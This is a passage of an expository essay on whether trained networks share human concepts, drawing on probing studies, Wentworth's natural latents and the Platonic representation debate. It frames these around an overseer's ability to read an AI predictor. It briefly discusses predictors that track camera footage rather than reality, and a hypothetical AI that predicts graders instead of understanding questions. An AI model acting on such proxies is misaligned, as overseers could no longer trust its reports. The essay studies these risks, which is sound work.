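Because orbital states are continuous, the invented tasks for orbits were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The orbit transformer often made similar predictions for very different physical states and different predictions for very similar ones.

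The finite version of the test covered Othello and a "lattice" game, in which each token moves a marker left or right along a row of squares or leaves it in place. Moving off either end is illegal. Five types of network learned to continue legal sequences in both games, and their top prediction was always legal on the lattice and legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. They extrapolated much less well. On a lattice of five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. In Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

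The errors involved different states that allow the same next moves, such as the three middle squares of the lattice or two Othello boards with the same legal moves. A network that only has to choose a legal next token could treat such states as one. That grouping, which sorts histories by the next observation alone, is the coarsest in Shalizi and Crutchfield's series.

Vafa and colleagues compared how well networks distinguish different states that share the same legal moves with how well they distinguish states that don't. The transformer's score for distinguishing Othello boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the lattice, its scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five types of network showed a gap in both games. When they fine-tuned networks to reproduce the Othello board, many of the incorrect boards the networks produced still had exactly the right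 legal moves.

A score of 0.46 is well above zero, so the networks tend to group the boards this way but don't fully merge them. The Othello scores come from only 210 openings of ten moves each.

In the same experiments, Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on new tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which colour has more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves got 95.6 per cent right, against 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. The first transformer had evidently learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even though it did no better than the second on either inductive bias score.

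### Kepler's variables and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had missed the force. They found one problem in the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network starts with no information about which bins are close together in space. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's position from its learned numbers with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. It is hard for a network to calculate a force that depends on distance when its map of space is this poor.

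Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, in a simpler setting with one planet and a sun fixed at the origin. They added noise to the past positions during training, because otherwise small errors in the network's predictions built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. With these changes, the networks predicted well. The variables that a linear probe could read most accurately now depended on how many past positions the network could see.

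| Past positions visible | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Here, the shape of the ellipse means its long and short half-axes and a vector giving its direction and elongation. The network that took up to 100 positions as input predicted the orbit more accurately but represented the force less cleanly.

A little algebra explains why the network with two positions needs the force. For a short time step Δt,

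next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, bends the path. Two positions alone don't show how the path bends, so the network has to calculate the bend from the planet's distance and direction from the sun. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it.

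Liu and colleagues say the ellipse gives better predictions because it is more resistant to noise. For example, suppose an object moves in a straight line at constant speed, and each recorded position has an independent random error of typical size s. Extending the line through the last two points by fifty steps gives a typical error of about 71s, while extending the best line through 100 points gives about 0.36s. Fitting a curved orbit to many points averages out the errors in the same way.

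The training score rewards accurate orbits, and the ellipse is a better summary than force for that purpose. Physicists value force because it also applies to situations unlike those they have already observed, but nothing in the training data rewarded that.

### How much is an R² of 0.9?

The force can still be recovered from the network with 100 positions. The sun is fixed at the origin and its strength is constant, so the planet's position determines the force exactly. A short calculation can therefore recover the force from any network that keeps an accurate position. A linear probe can't do that calculation on the position alone, because the force is not a weighted sum of the coordinates.

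Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without two reference points. The floor is the score one could get from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best possible score from everything the network received. A fairer measure is then

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one experiment, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. When the data changed, the R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the available range also narrowed, from a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82 to a floor of 0.09 and a ceiling of 0.47. The network recovered 78 per cent of that range before the change and 82 per cent after it, so the lower R² did not indicate that the network had lost information.

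For the orbits, the ceiling is essentially 1. The floor probably differs between the two networks. By a rough calculation, a weighted sum of two input positions explains only a small fraction of the variation in force, so the score of 0.999 reflects something the network computed. With three or more positions, a weighted sum can approximate the acceleration one step earlier, so some of the 0.9 could come straight from the inputs.

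Liu and colleagues also tested a different sense of "contain" than Vafa and colleagues did. Their probes show that force can be decoded from the network with two positions, but not that this network would extrapolate from force if fine-tuned on a new task. Probes can only find variables that someone thought to look for, and the ellipse was an obvious candidate because Kepler had already described it.

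### Othello boards, belief states and chess

Several older results are more encouraging. The best known is from 2022, when researchers used a probe to read the board from an Othello network's activations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they then changed the activations to match a board with one disc flipped, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A 2023 follow-up got the same effect by shifting the activations along linear directions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

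These networks therefore use the board when they choose a move, but the networks that Vafa and colleagues tested did not reliably extrapolate from it. The two findings are compatible. The first can reassure an overseer who reads the board with a probe, but the second should worry one who fine-tunes a network on a few labelled cases and trusts it with the rest.

Belief states test the theory of optimal prediction more directly. A belief state is a set of probabilities for the hidden state of a process, given everything observed so far. Take the lamp that may flash every third second, and an observer who starts with no idea where it is in its cycle. After one dark second, the chances that the next possible flash is one, two or three seconds away are 40, 40 and 20 per cent. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the output of processes like this. *Beliefs in feedback*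 (2026) describes how the transformer's activations contained a linear image of the belief states, including the fractal pattern that they form for some processes. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that the match isn't always exact, because the attention mechanism alters the ideal pattern.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found belief states in six openly available language models that had not been trained on such processes. They prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, while interventions that kept the right belief made them only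 slightly worse.

In three of the four families of processes that Balcells and colleagues studied, the belief state contains more than the probabilities for the next letter, and the probes recovered some of the extra information. So a network trained on next-token prediction can keep distinctions that predicting the next token doesn't require. This is a reason not to read too much into the lean towards legal moves in Othello. However, Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so the study can't show how often belief states fail to form. On ten of the processes, the smallest model did no better than a predictor that sees only the latest letter.

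Chess offers evidence about concepts that people developed. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues probed every layer for human chess concepts at many points during training. One was the "bishop pair", meaning a player still has both bishops. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair was clearest late in training, in the middle to late layers.

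However, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that human concepts were strong in the early layers of a chess transformer but faded in the deeper ones. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites 2025 work by Schut and colleagues that identified some of chess networks' own concepts and found that people could learn them.

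AlphaZero is about as favourable a case as one could choose for finding human concepts in a network. People developed the idea of the bishop pair because it helps them win at chess, and AlphaZero was trained to win. Finding the concept in AlphaZero is therefore little evidence that networks learn concepts that don't help with their tasks.

### What video models keep of a hidden object

Video models are closer to the SmartVault. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, has an encoder that turns patches of video into internal features and a predictor that fills in the features of hidden patches without having to generate their pixels.

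Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on each layer of a video world model's encoder to tell ordinary videos from impossible ones, such as a video in which an object vanishes. The probes' accuracy jumped from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent roughly a third of the way through the network. Probes could read a moving ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about the depth where accuracy jumped.

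The encoder spreads direction across many components instead of representing it as a physics textbook would. Joseph and colleagues had to remove 40 to 50 components before a probe could no longer detect direction. When they tried to change the direction by adjusting a single component, the result was more than 80 degrees off target, but adjusting all of them brought it within half a degree. The components that carried direction also barely overlapped with those that distinguished possible from impossible videos, whereas a conventional physics simulator would use the same variable for both purposes.

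How strong such knowledge appears depends heavily on the probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, tested an earlier V-JEPA model on pairs of similar videos, counting a pair as correct only if the probe judged both videos correctly. A linear probe on averaged features got 47.5 per cent of pairs right, while a probe that could follow the order of events got 95 per cent. The videos matter too. On a different set, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that linear probes on V-JEPA 2 separated possible from impossible events only 58 per cent of the time.

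A video model can also encode physics that its output violates. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate video by gradually removing noise. Linear probes on the best model identified physically plausible videos with 81 per cent accuracy, while probes on the compressed video it takes as input did no better than chance. Probes worked best around block 22 of 30, but corrupting blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of the generated videos most.

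In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, the study closest to the owner's problem, Xie and Alanwar (2026) rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball and later opens. They compared V-JEPA 2's prediction for the inside of the box with two versions of the scene, one with the ball and one without. Half a second after the box closed, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in only 5 per cent of scenes. Yet a linear probe on the encoder identified what was in the closed box with at least 91 per cent accuracy throughout the 3.5-second test.

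So the encoder had the information, but the predictor made little use of it. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's own probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes. But a new probe trained on the predictor's output could almost perfectly distinguish boxes that had held a ball from boxes that hadn't. Some trace of the ball had therefore survived in a form the first probe couldn't detect.

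With real hands, the problem started earlier, in the encoder. A linear probe on the encoder detected a coin in an open palm with 75 to 89 per cent accuracy, but only 56 to 59 per cent once the hand closed, where guessing would give 50. The encoder may have discarded most of the information here, though a linear probe alone can't establish that.

These failures depend on the training and the test conditions. The middle-sized version of V-JEPA 2 tracked a hidden moving ball for about a second when Xie and Alanwar hid most of the rest of the frame, as in its original training, but for less than 0.3 seconds when the rest was visible. Another 3,000 training steps on scenes with boxes made it predict the ball inside the box every time.

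That extra training also raised the model's score on IntPhys, a standard test of intuitive physics, from 84 to 93 per cent. But similar training that never required the model to predict the contents of a box raised the score to 94 per cent. So an overseer can't infer from a high IntPhys score that a model tracks what is inside a closed container.

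## When two learners must share a concept, and how far they do

Trained networks sometimes settle on variables that people would recognise, such as an Othello board or the shape of an orbit, and sometimes lose track of something as simple as a ball in a box. An overseer would like to know in advance which human concepts a predictor will share. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has developed the best-known optimistic answer, the natural abstraction hypothesis. His project plan, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

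- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains whatever matters about it far away.
- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence.* Many different kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries.

An overseer needs all three. Even if the world abstracts well, AI systems could all converge on concepts that people don't use.

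### Why a short summary might be enough

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth illustrates abstractability with his water bottle. The bottle contains more than 10²³ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

Wentworth's explanation relies on his telephone theorem, named after the party game in which a whispered message passes down a line of people. He proved it for worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. Over a long enough chain of neighbours, noise wipes out any information that isn't conserved almost perfectly. The rattling of one molecule in the bottle therefore makes no predictable difference across the room, but the bottle's position does.

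The information about a system that survives at a distance can depend on the direction. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agrees that the useful summary of the house may differ between the two beams. A predictor that sees the SmartVault through a single camera is much like an observer standing in one beam.

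As evidence that learners converge on the same concepts, Wentworth points to how babies learn words. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple" that finding the right one by elimination would take, by his rough count, about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must start with a short list of things that a word could plausibly mean.

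That seems right, but it's weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because a baby and its parents have the same kind of brain and so could share a short list of candidate concepts that a neural network doesn't. Wentworth also concedes that a system can perform well without having recognisable concepts. It could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and perform optimally even though everything in between looks like noise. He expects training that favours robust solutions to produce recognisable concepts, but this is a conjecture.

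### Alice's latent and Bob's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result that is narrower than the hypothesis but exact. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same data, which come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a latent (A for Alice, B for Bob), a variable that the agent uses to explain the data but doesn't observe directly. The result depends on two assumptions.

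- Alice and Bob agree on the observables: they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Each latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once Alice knows A, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂, and the same goes for Bob and B. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) P(X₂ | A). Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a *mediator*.

Bob's latent can otherwise be anything at all. Alice wants to be sure, without knowing what Bob chose, that her latent is a function of his, so that H(A|B) = 0. The theorem states that she can be sure of this exactly when A can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone:

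A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that both mediates and passes this test is a *natural latent*.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose Bob's latent has the value b. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, A, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. (If A took some value with probability p given b, independence would require p = p × p, so p must be 0 or 1.)

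The proof that the condition is necessary relies on Bob's freedom to choose any mediator as his latent. He could choose X₁ itself, which is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ from hearing X₁ again. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well.

The guarantee can fail with just two bits. Suppose each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree 90 per cent of the time. Alice uses the first bit as her latent and Bob uses the second. Their predictions are identical and both latents are mediators, but knowing Bob's latent still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. No other choice of latent would give Alice an exact guarantee, because only a constant can be read with certainty from either bit alone, and a constant doesn't explain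 why the bits tend to agree.

### Temperature and a biased coin

Gas temperature comes close to satisfying both conditions. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks. Either chunk contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting those of the other, because chaotic motion has scrambled any other connection between them. So any model that explains what the chunks have in common must come close to determining the temperature, even if its builder had no concept of temperature.

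Real cases are nearly always approximate like this one, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent falls short of making the parts independent, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either part leaves about Alice's latent. Then

H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the majority side, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She starts out considering every bias equally likely. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, both batches will have the same majority side, so someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side. The bound implies that the bias determines that side to within about 0.12 bits. The true figure, calculated directly, is about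 0.04 bits.

The majority side is not a natural latent. If 90 per cent of the first batch came up heads, about 90 per cent of the second probably will too, and "mostly heads" doesn't capture that. But the proof of sufficiency requires only that Bob's latent is a mediator and that Alice's can be read from each part. This helps an overseer, whose concepts rarely explain everything that two parts of the world have in common. If the predictor's internal state explains all of it, the overseer's concept only has to be readable from each part.

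### The theorem applied to a predictor

An optimal predictor's internal state is a mediator between past and future, because it captures everything about the past that helps with forecasting. The theorem therefore applies with X₁ as the past and X₂ as the future. The state of every optimal predictor determines any concept that someone could work out from the past alone and also from the future alone.

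The lamp that may flash every third second clearly passes the test. A long enough record of either its past or its future shows where it is in its cycle, so every optimal predictor must track that position. Consent in the hospital example fails the test because no future count of occupied beds shows whether a patient agreed to stay.

The failing loop in the SmartVault is an intermediate case. The earlier footage and the plan reveal the diamond's fate, but the next day's footage contains almost no information about it, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a predictor that forecasts only one day ahead. A year of footage leaves only about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, and a predictor that forecasts the whole year optimally can have no more uncertainty than that.

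Wentworth and Lorell also describe natural latents in systems that change on two time scales. The walker in the network of communities is such a system. The community is an approximate natural latent for the walker's positions at two times, provided the times are close enough together that the walker probably hasn't left. Either position reveals the community, and once the community is known, the earlier position gives almost no further information about the later one.

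Their theorem concerns what a latent determines, but they also expect learners to represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, which makes it useful to a system that must pass information through a narrow channel. It is also the largest quantity that can be recovered from every part of the data, so it suits a system that must work even when any one input is unreliable.

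The orbit networks in Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this expectation fairly well. Any stretch of a planet's path reveals its ellipse and its timing along the ellipse, and these determine every other stretch. The network given 100 past positions represented the ellipse more cleanly than the force, which changes from moment to moment. So even where natural latents exist, they may be Kepler's variables rather than the ones physicists value most.

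### Where the guarantee runs out

Alice and Bob must agree on the observables, but an overseer wants a predictor because it forecasts better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only on the two parts in question, so Alice and Bob can disagree about everything else. This weaker requirement is probably met in much of ordinary life. In the SmartVault, though, the owner and the predictor are most likely to disagree about footage when someone has tampered with the camera.

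The guarantee also applies only to the average over cases. Suppose one video in a thousand contains a looped recording, the thief takes the diamond in half of these, and all other videos show plainly where the diamond is. Someone who sees only the morning's footage, or only the afternoon's, then has an average uncertainty of roughly 0.006 bits about where the diamond is. The theorem guarantees that any mediator determines the diamond's location to within about 0.012 bits on average, but a predictor that can't tell theft from safety in any of the looped videos also meets that standard.

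Alice and Bob also need to divide the data in the same way, and the choice of parts matters. If the data are 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias, one roll reveals very little about the bias, but 500 rolls reveal a lot. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping the rolls into two large batches instead of treating each as a separate part. With a die the good grouping is obvious. It's less clear what the parts should be when one party learns from text and the other from sight, sound and conversation. (Engineers can sometimes create suitable parts by adding sensors.)

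There may be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part alone and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. The two bits that agree 90 per cent of the time have no exact natural latent, and many everyday relationships look more like those bits than like a gas. For example, a person's diet and health are related, but it would be surprising if a single quantity could be determined from either one and explained the whole connection. The theorem doesn't establish how often good natural latents exist, which is an empirical question.

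Finally, the conclusion guarantees only that a learner contains the concept in the "determined" sense. Let X₁ and X₂ each be a thousand bits, chosen at random except that both strings have the same parity. Parity is then an exact natural latent, because either string reveals it and nothing else connects them. Bob's latent must determine the parity, but Bob may have used X₁ itself as his latent. Reading off the parity would then require solving the parity problem, which ordinary training handles badly. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even with natural latents, two agents "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to them.

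An overseer can sometimes use the theorem to rule out that a model lacks a concept, but the theorem doesn't show that the overseer can access the concept.

### Do trained networks converge?

Researchers can also measure directly whether different networks represent things similarly. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks get more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

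Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours, the pictures to which a vision model gave the most similar activations. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. With ten neighbours per picture, unrelated models would share about 1 per cent by chance. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable. Scores that compare all the pictures at once also appeared to rise. One of these, centered kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether two models treat the same pairs as similar.

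Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size alone can inflate such scores. The CKA that two unrelated networks get by chance grows with the ratio of their width (how many numbers they use to describe each picture) to the number of pictures. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, such as 1,200 for a 30-layer network and a 40-layer one. Researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair, which will score above a typical pair even if the networks are unrelated.

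To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, searched again for the best-matching layers, and repeated this many times. They took a high value c from the results as the new zero, and rescaled each real score to

(score − c) / (highest possible score − c),

with anything below c counting as zero. After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in shared neighbours remained. The models agreed about which pictures were close to each other without agreeing about how close. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker pattern the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

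Later in 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question. It objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure connects all the pictures in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share.

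Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this global overlap also tended to grow with model size. Agreement fell quickly once You and colleagues required the links to have similar lengths. At a setting where a 10 per cent mismatch in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the models kept 39 per cent of their local agreement and 35 per cent of their global agreement. A stricter test must lower the scores, so it is more informative that larger models also lost much of their advantage over smaller ones.

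In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) doubt both corrections. They found that about 88 per cent of the links two spanning trees share join a picture to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one.

Shi and colleagues also traced why the CKA trend disappeared to a detail of the calibration. The pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the zero point, even if a different pair gave the best real score. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 before calibration to −0.85 after. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

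The evidence on both sides is thin. Two of the four families have only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically convincing. A routine choice about how to normalise the activations can also reverse the results, including the local trend that survived the original recalibration. In the BLOOMZ family, it changed the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap, measured halfway through the networks, from 0.84 to −0.92.

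### How much do they share?

For an overseer, the amount of agreement matters at least as much as the trend. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap in ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models on image sets of different sizes. The typical overlap fell from 9.1 per cent with 256 images to 0.85 per cent with 16,384, which was still about 14 times the rate expected by chance.

Koepke and colleagues reported a similar collapse in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test, which measures finer distinctions as images are added. An image's ten nearest neighbours among thousands resemble it much more closely than its ten nearest among a few hundred. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed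 roughly stable.

Either way, the models agree better about broad groupings than about close comparisons, and an overseer often needs the close comparisons. Any vision model would place a picture of the real diamond near a picture of a good fake, and knowing that two models both place these pictures near other pictures of jewellery doesn't help tell the diamond from the fake.

Networks can score as highly similar without having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.61 between trained models but 0.86 between untrained ones with random weights. Except in mathematics, the models were also more alike on problems most of them got wrong than on problems most got right. The scores are uncalibrated, so their exact values deserve little trust, but an overseer can't treat a high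 CKA as a sign that two networks have learned the same thing.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information that predicts whether their own answers will be correct. They trained a linear probe on one model and applied it to another, where it was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 63 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers, depending on the test. The models therefore shared a little decodable information but made little use of it, at least where Usama and Chang intervened.

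Even if two models agreed perfectly, that wouldn't settle what they agree about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old puzzle of Fodor's. If an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, does the state represent dogs, dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, or a certain pattern of light on the retina? We can't tell from correlations, because the state correlates with all of these. Landau and Keren argue that we have to look at what the rest of the system does with the state.

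Two predictors given video of the SmartVault could represent every video identically, with the same distances between them, while both track whether the footage shows a diamond rather than whether the diamond is there. Agreement between machines is therefore evidence that they agree with people only if the comparison includes people.

### The world or the photo album

If networks do converge to some extent, Huh and colleagues' explanation is that one reality lies behind all the data and any sufficiently capable learner will approximate it. A more modest explanation is that the networks learned from the same people. Humans decided what to photograph and how to frame it, and they wrote the captions and the text used to train the language models. A vision model and a language model may both group cats with dogs because people photograph and write about them in similar ways.

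Usama and Chang cite 2025 research that found networks become similar partly because their training data and tasks overlap. The comparisons of captioned pictures can't separate the two explanations, since all the pictures come from collections that people assembled. A better test would compare networks trained on data that no human selected, such as raw readings from instruments with unfamiliar sensors, although people would still have designed the instruments.

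AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is only a partial exception, because people invented chess.

Two learners might share concepts because the world is structured that way, or only because both learned from data that people produced. For an overseer of today's language models, the second explanation is almost as good as the first, since a model trained on human writing has a strong reason to learn the categories people write with, whether or not those categories have a basis in physics. The difference matters when the training data change. Concepts that come from the world should survive a switch to sensor readings, simulations or an AI system's own experience, but the overseer can rely on concepts that come from human data only while people keep supplying most of it.

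### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought its contents were very unlikely to translate into human terms, even if we could see past the raw numbers.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to whether natural abstraction holds. If it fails badly, he argues, most technical plans for safe AI fail too, because people can't reliably instruct a system in terms that have no faithful counterpart inside it. A system told to "keep humans around" might keep something we would not consider human. He would then consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable, but he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20 per cent. In the more realistic version of the worry,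 he notes, a translation between human concepts and the system's exists, but it is so long that people would need great precision to get it into the system.

Yudkowsky's reply, posted the next day, was milder than his earlier statement. He expects an AI's concepts to noticeably match ours when they serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if the AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less of a match in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

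Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't in the environment, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. It might sort problems by how well seven different categories of method work on them. Yudkowsky allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart, but he considers human values heavily reflective.

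It isn't always clear which concepts are reflective. One participant in the discussion listed "marriage", along with "apple" and "gluon", as a concept that is not. Another objected that after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had.

The natural latents theorem gives some support to Yudkowsky's ordering. Electrons and temperatures leave traces in many separate places, so many predictors have to determine them. "Easy to understand" leaves traces only where there are people, so fewer predictors have to determine it.

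But a language model's training data are full of human behaviour. When a proof confuses several readers, their confusion is evidence that the proof is hard, so tracking how hard people find things should help a model predict what they write, even if nothing is hard for the model in the same way. For such a model, the dispute depends on how clearly human behaviour reveals the concept in question, and values may be a much harder case than difficulty. A predictor trained only on camera footage of a vault has far less evidence about human concepts, and Yudkowsky's pessimism seems better founded there.

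Wentworth also offered an extreme case against his own position, similar to Nozick's Martian: an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. The simulation contains people, and so in some sense their concepts, but the AI doesn't reason with those concepts. One participant thought it would at least need human concepts to answer exam questions. Wentworth replied that it could instead model the grader as a physical system and predict which answers would be marked correct, without considering what the questions mean.

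The same participant asked why it would matter whether the AI uses our concepts if it can always act as though it did. Another answered that it matters when nobody is there to react. While a person is present, the AI can predict that person's actual reaction. Once it acts alone, it has to judge what a human would accept using something inside its own model. Whatever it learned to use for that purpose matched human reactions during training, but may generalise in ways no person would. In the terms used for the four senses of "contain", human approval would be determined by the AI's state, and perhaps even decodable from that state, but it would not be what the AI extrapolates from.

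No real system could have enough computing power to run such a simulation, and Wentworth doesn't expect one to work this way. The example is a better guide to where growing computing power could lead than to current models.

Yudkowsky guessed that more of their disagreement was about a separate question, whether current training methods can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if the AI already has a concept that fits. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect those methods to do this either.

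## Why concepts used for evaluation are the hard case

Temperature is an easy concept for two learners to share. It can be measured from either half of a container of gas, it depends only on the gas's present state, and anyone who wants to predict the gas's behavior needs it. The concept of a tree is nearly as easy to share. But overseers mostly ask about harm, consent, theft and whether people are still in control, and research on shared concepts rarely addresses these. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 post about natural latents, criticizes researchers for using gases, dogs and trees as their standard examples, and very rarely loyalty or goodness.

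### Same object, different past

Even the closest examination can't distinguish a banknote from its perfect forgery. Physics predicts the same future for both in a till, though only one came from the central bank. Examining a bracelet also can't show whether its wearer got it as a gift or took it from a friend's drawer.

The difference usually leaves traces elsewhere, such as a serial number shared by two notes or the friend's memory of finding the drawer empty. Tracking where the bracelet came from helps a predictor that has to forecast the friend's behaviour, but not one that only has to forecast how the bracelet looks.

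Other concepts depend on an object's relations to people and rules. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that a piece of wood is a pawn because the players commit to the rules of chess, not because of anything in the wood. Nobody would invent the concept without first having the game. A predictor trained on footage of chess games would still benefit from learning the concept, because a piece's status determines how it moves. But a perfect counterfeit note buys as much in a shop as a genuine one, so a predictor trained on footage of the shop would learn "passes as money" and not "is genuine".

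The two can come apart for theft as well. Take 100 bracelets that have changed hands, and suppose they divide like this:

| | Former owner complains | Nobody complains |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 30 | 20 |
| Given | 5 | 45 |

(The five are gifts that the giver regrets and reports as thefts.) Owners complain about 60 per cent of thefts and 10 per cent of gifts, so a predictor with only rough information about the owners benefits from tracking theft. Knowing whether a case is a theft or a gift reduces its uncertainty about a complaint by about 0.21 bits. But a predictor that knows the owners well enough to foresee every complaint gains nothing from the concept of theft. It can sort the cases by whether the owner will complain, and an overseer who treated each predicted complaint as a theft, and every other case as a gift, would be right 75 times out of 100 but would miss every theft that nobody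 noticed.

Whether people control a system depends more on what would happen if they intervened than on what has happened so far. A car with a cut brake line moves just like one with working brakes until the driver brakes. A mechanic could find the cut, but a predictor trained on drives in which nobody braked would not become more accurate on those drives by tracking it. Records of people supervising AI systems may likewise include few interventions, since people seldom try to take back control of a system that seems to be working.

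Whether an action harms someone depends on how they would have fared without it, which a camera can't record. Amputating a foot harms a healthy person but may save someone with gangrene. Consent depends on what the doctors had told the patient and on what would have happened if the patient had refused.

### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

A detective with no view about right and wrong could in principle establish who took the bracelet and whether the owner agreed. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that evaluative concepts may pose a deeper problem, now called *shapelessness*.

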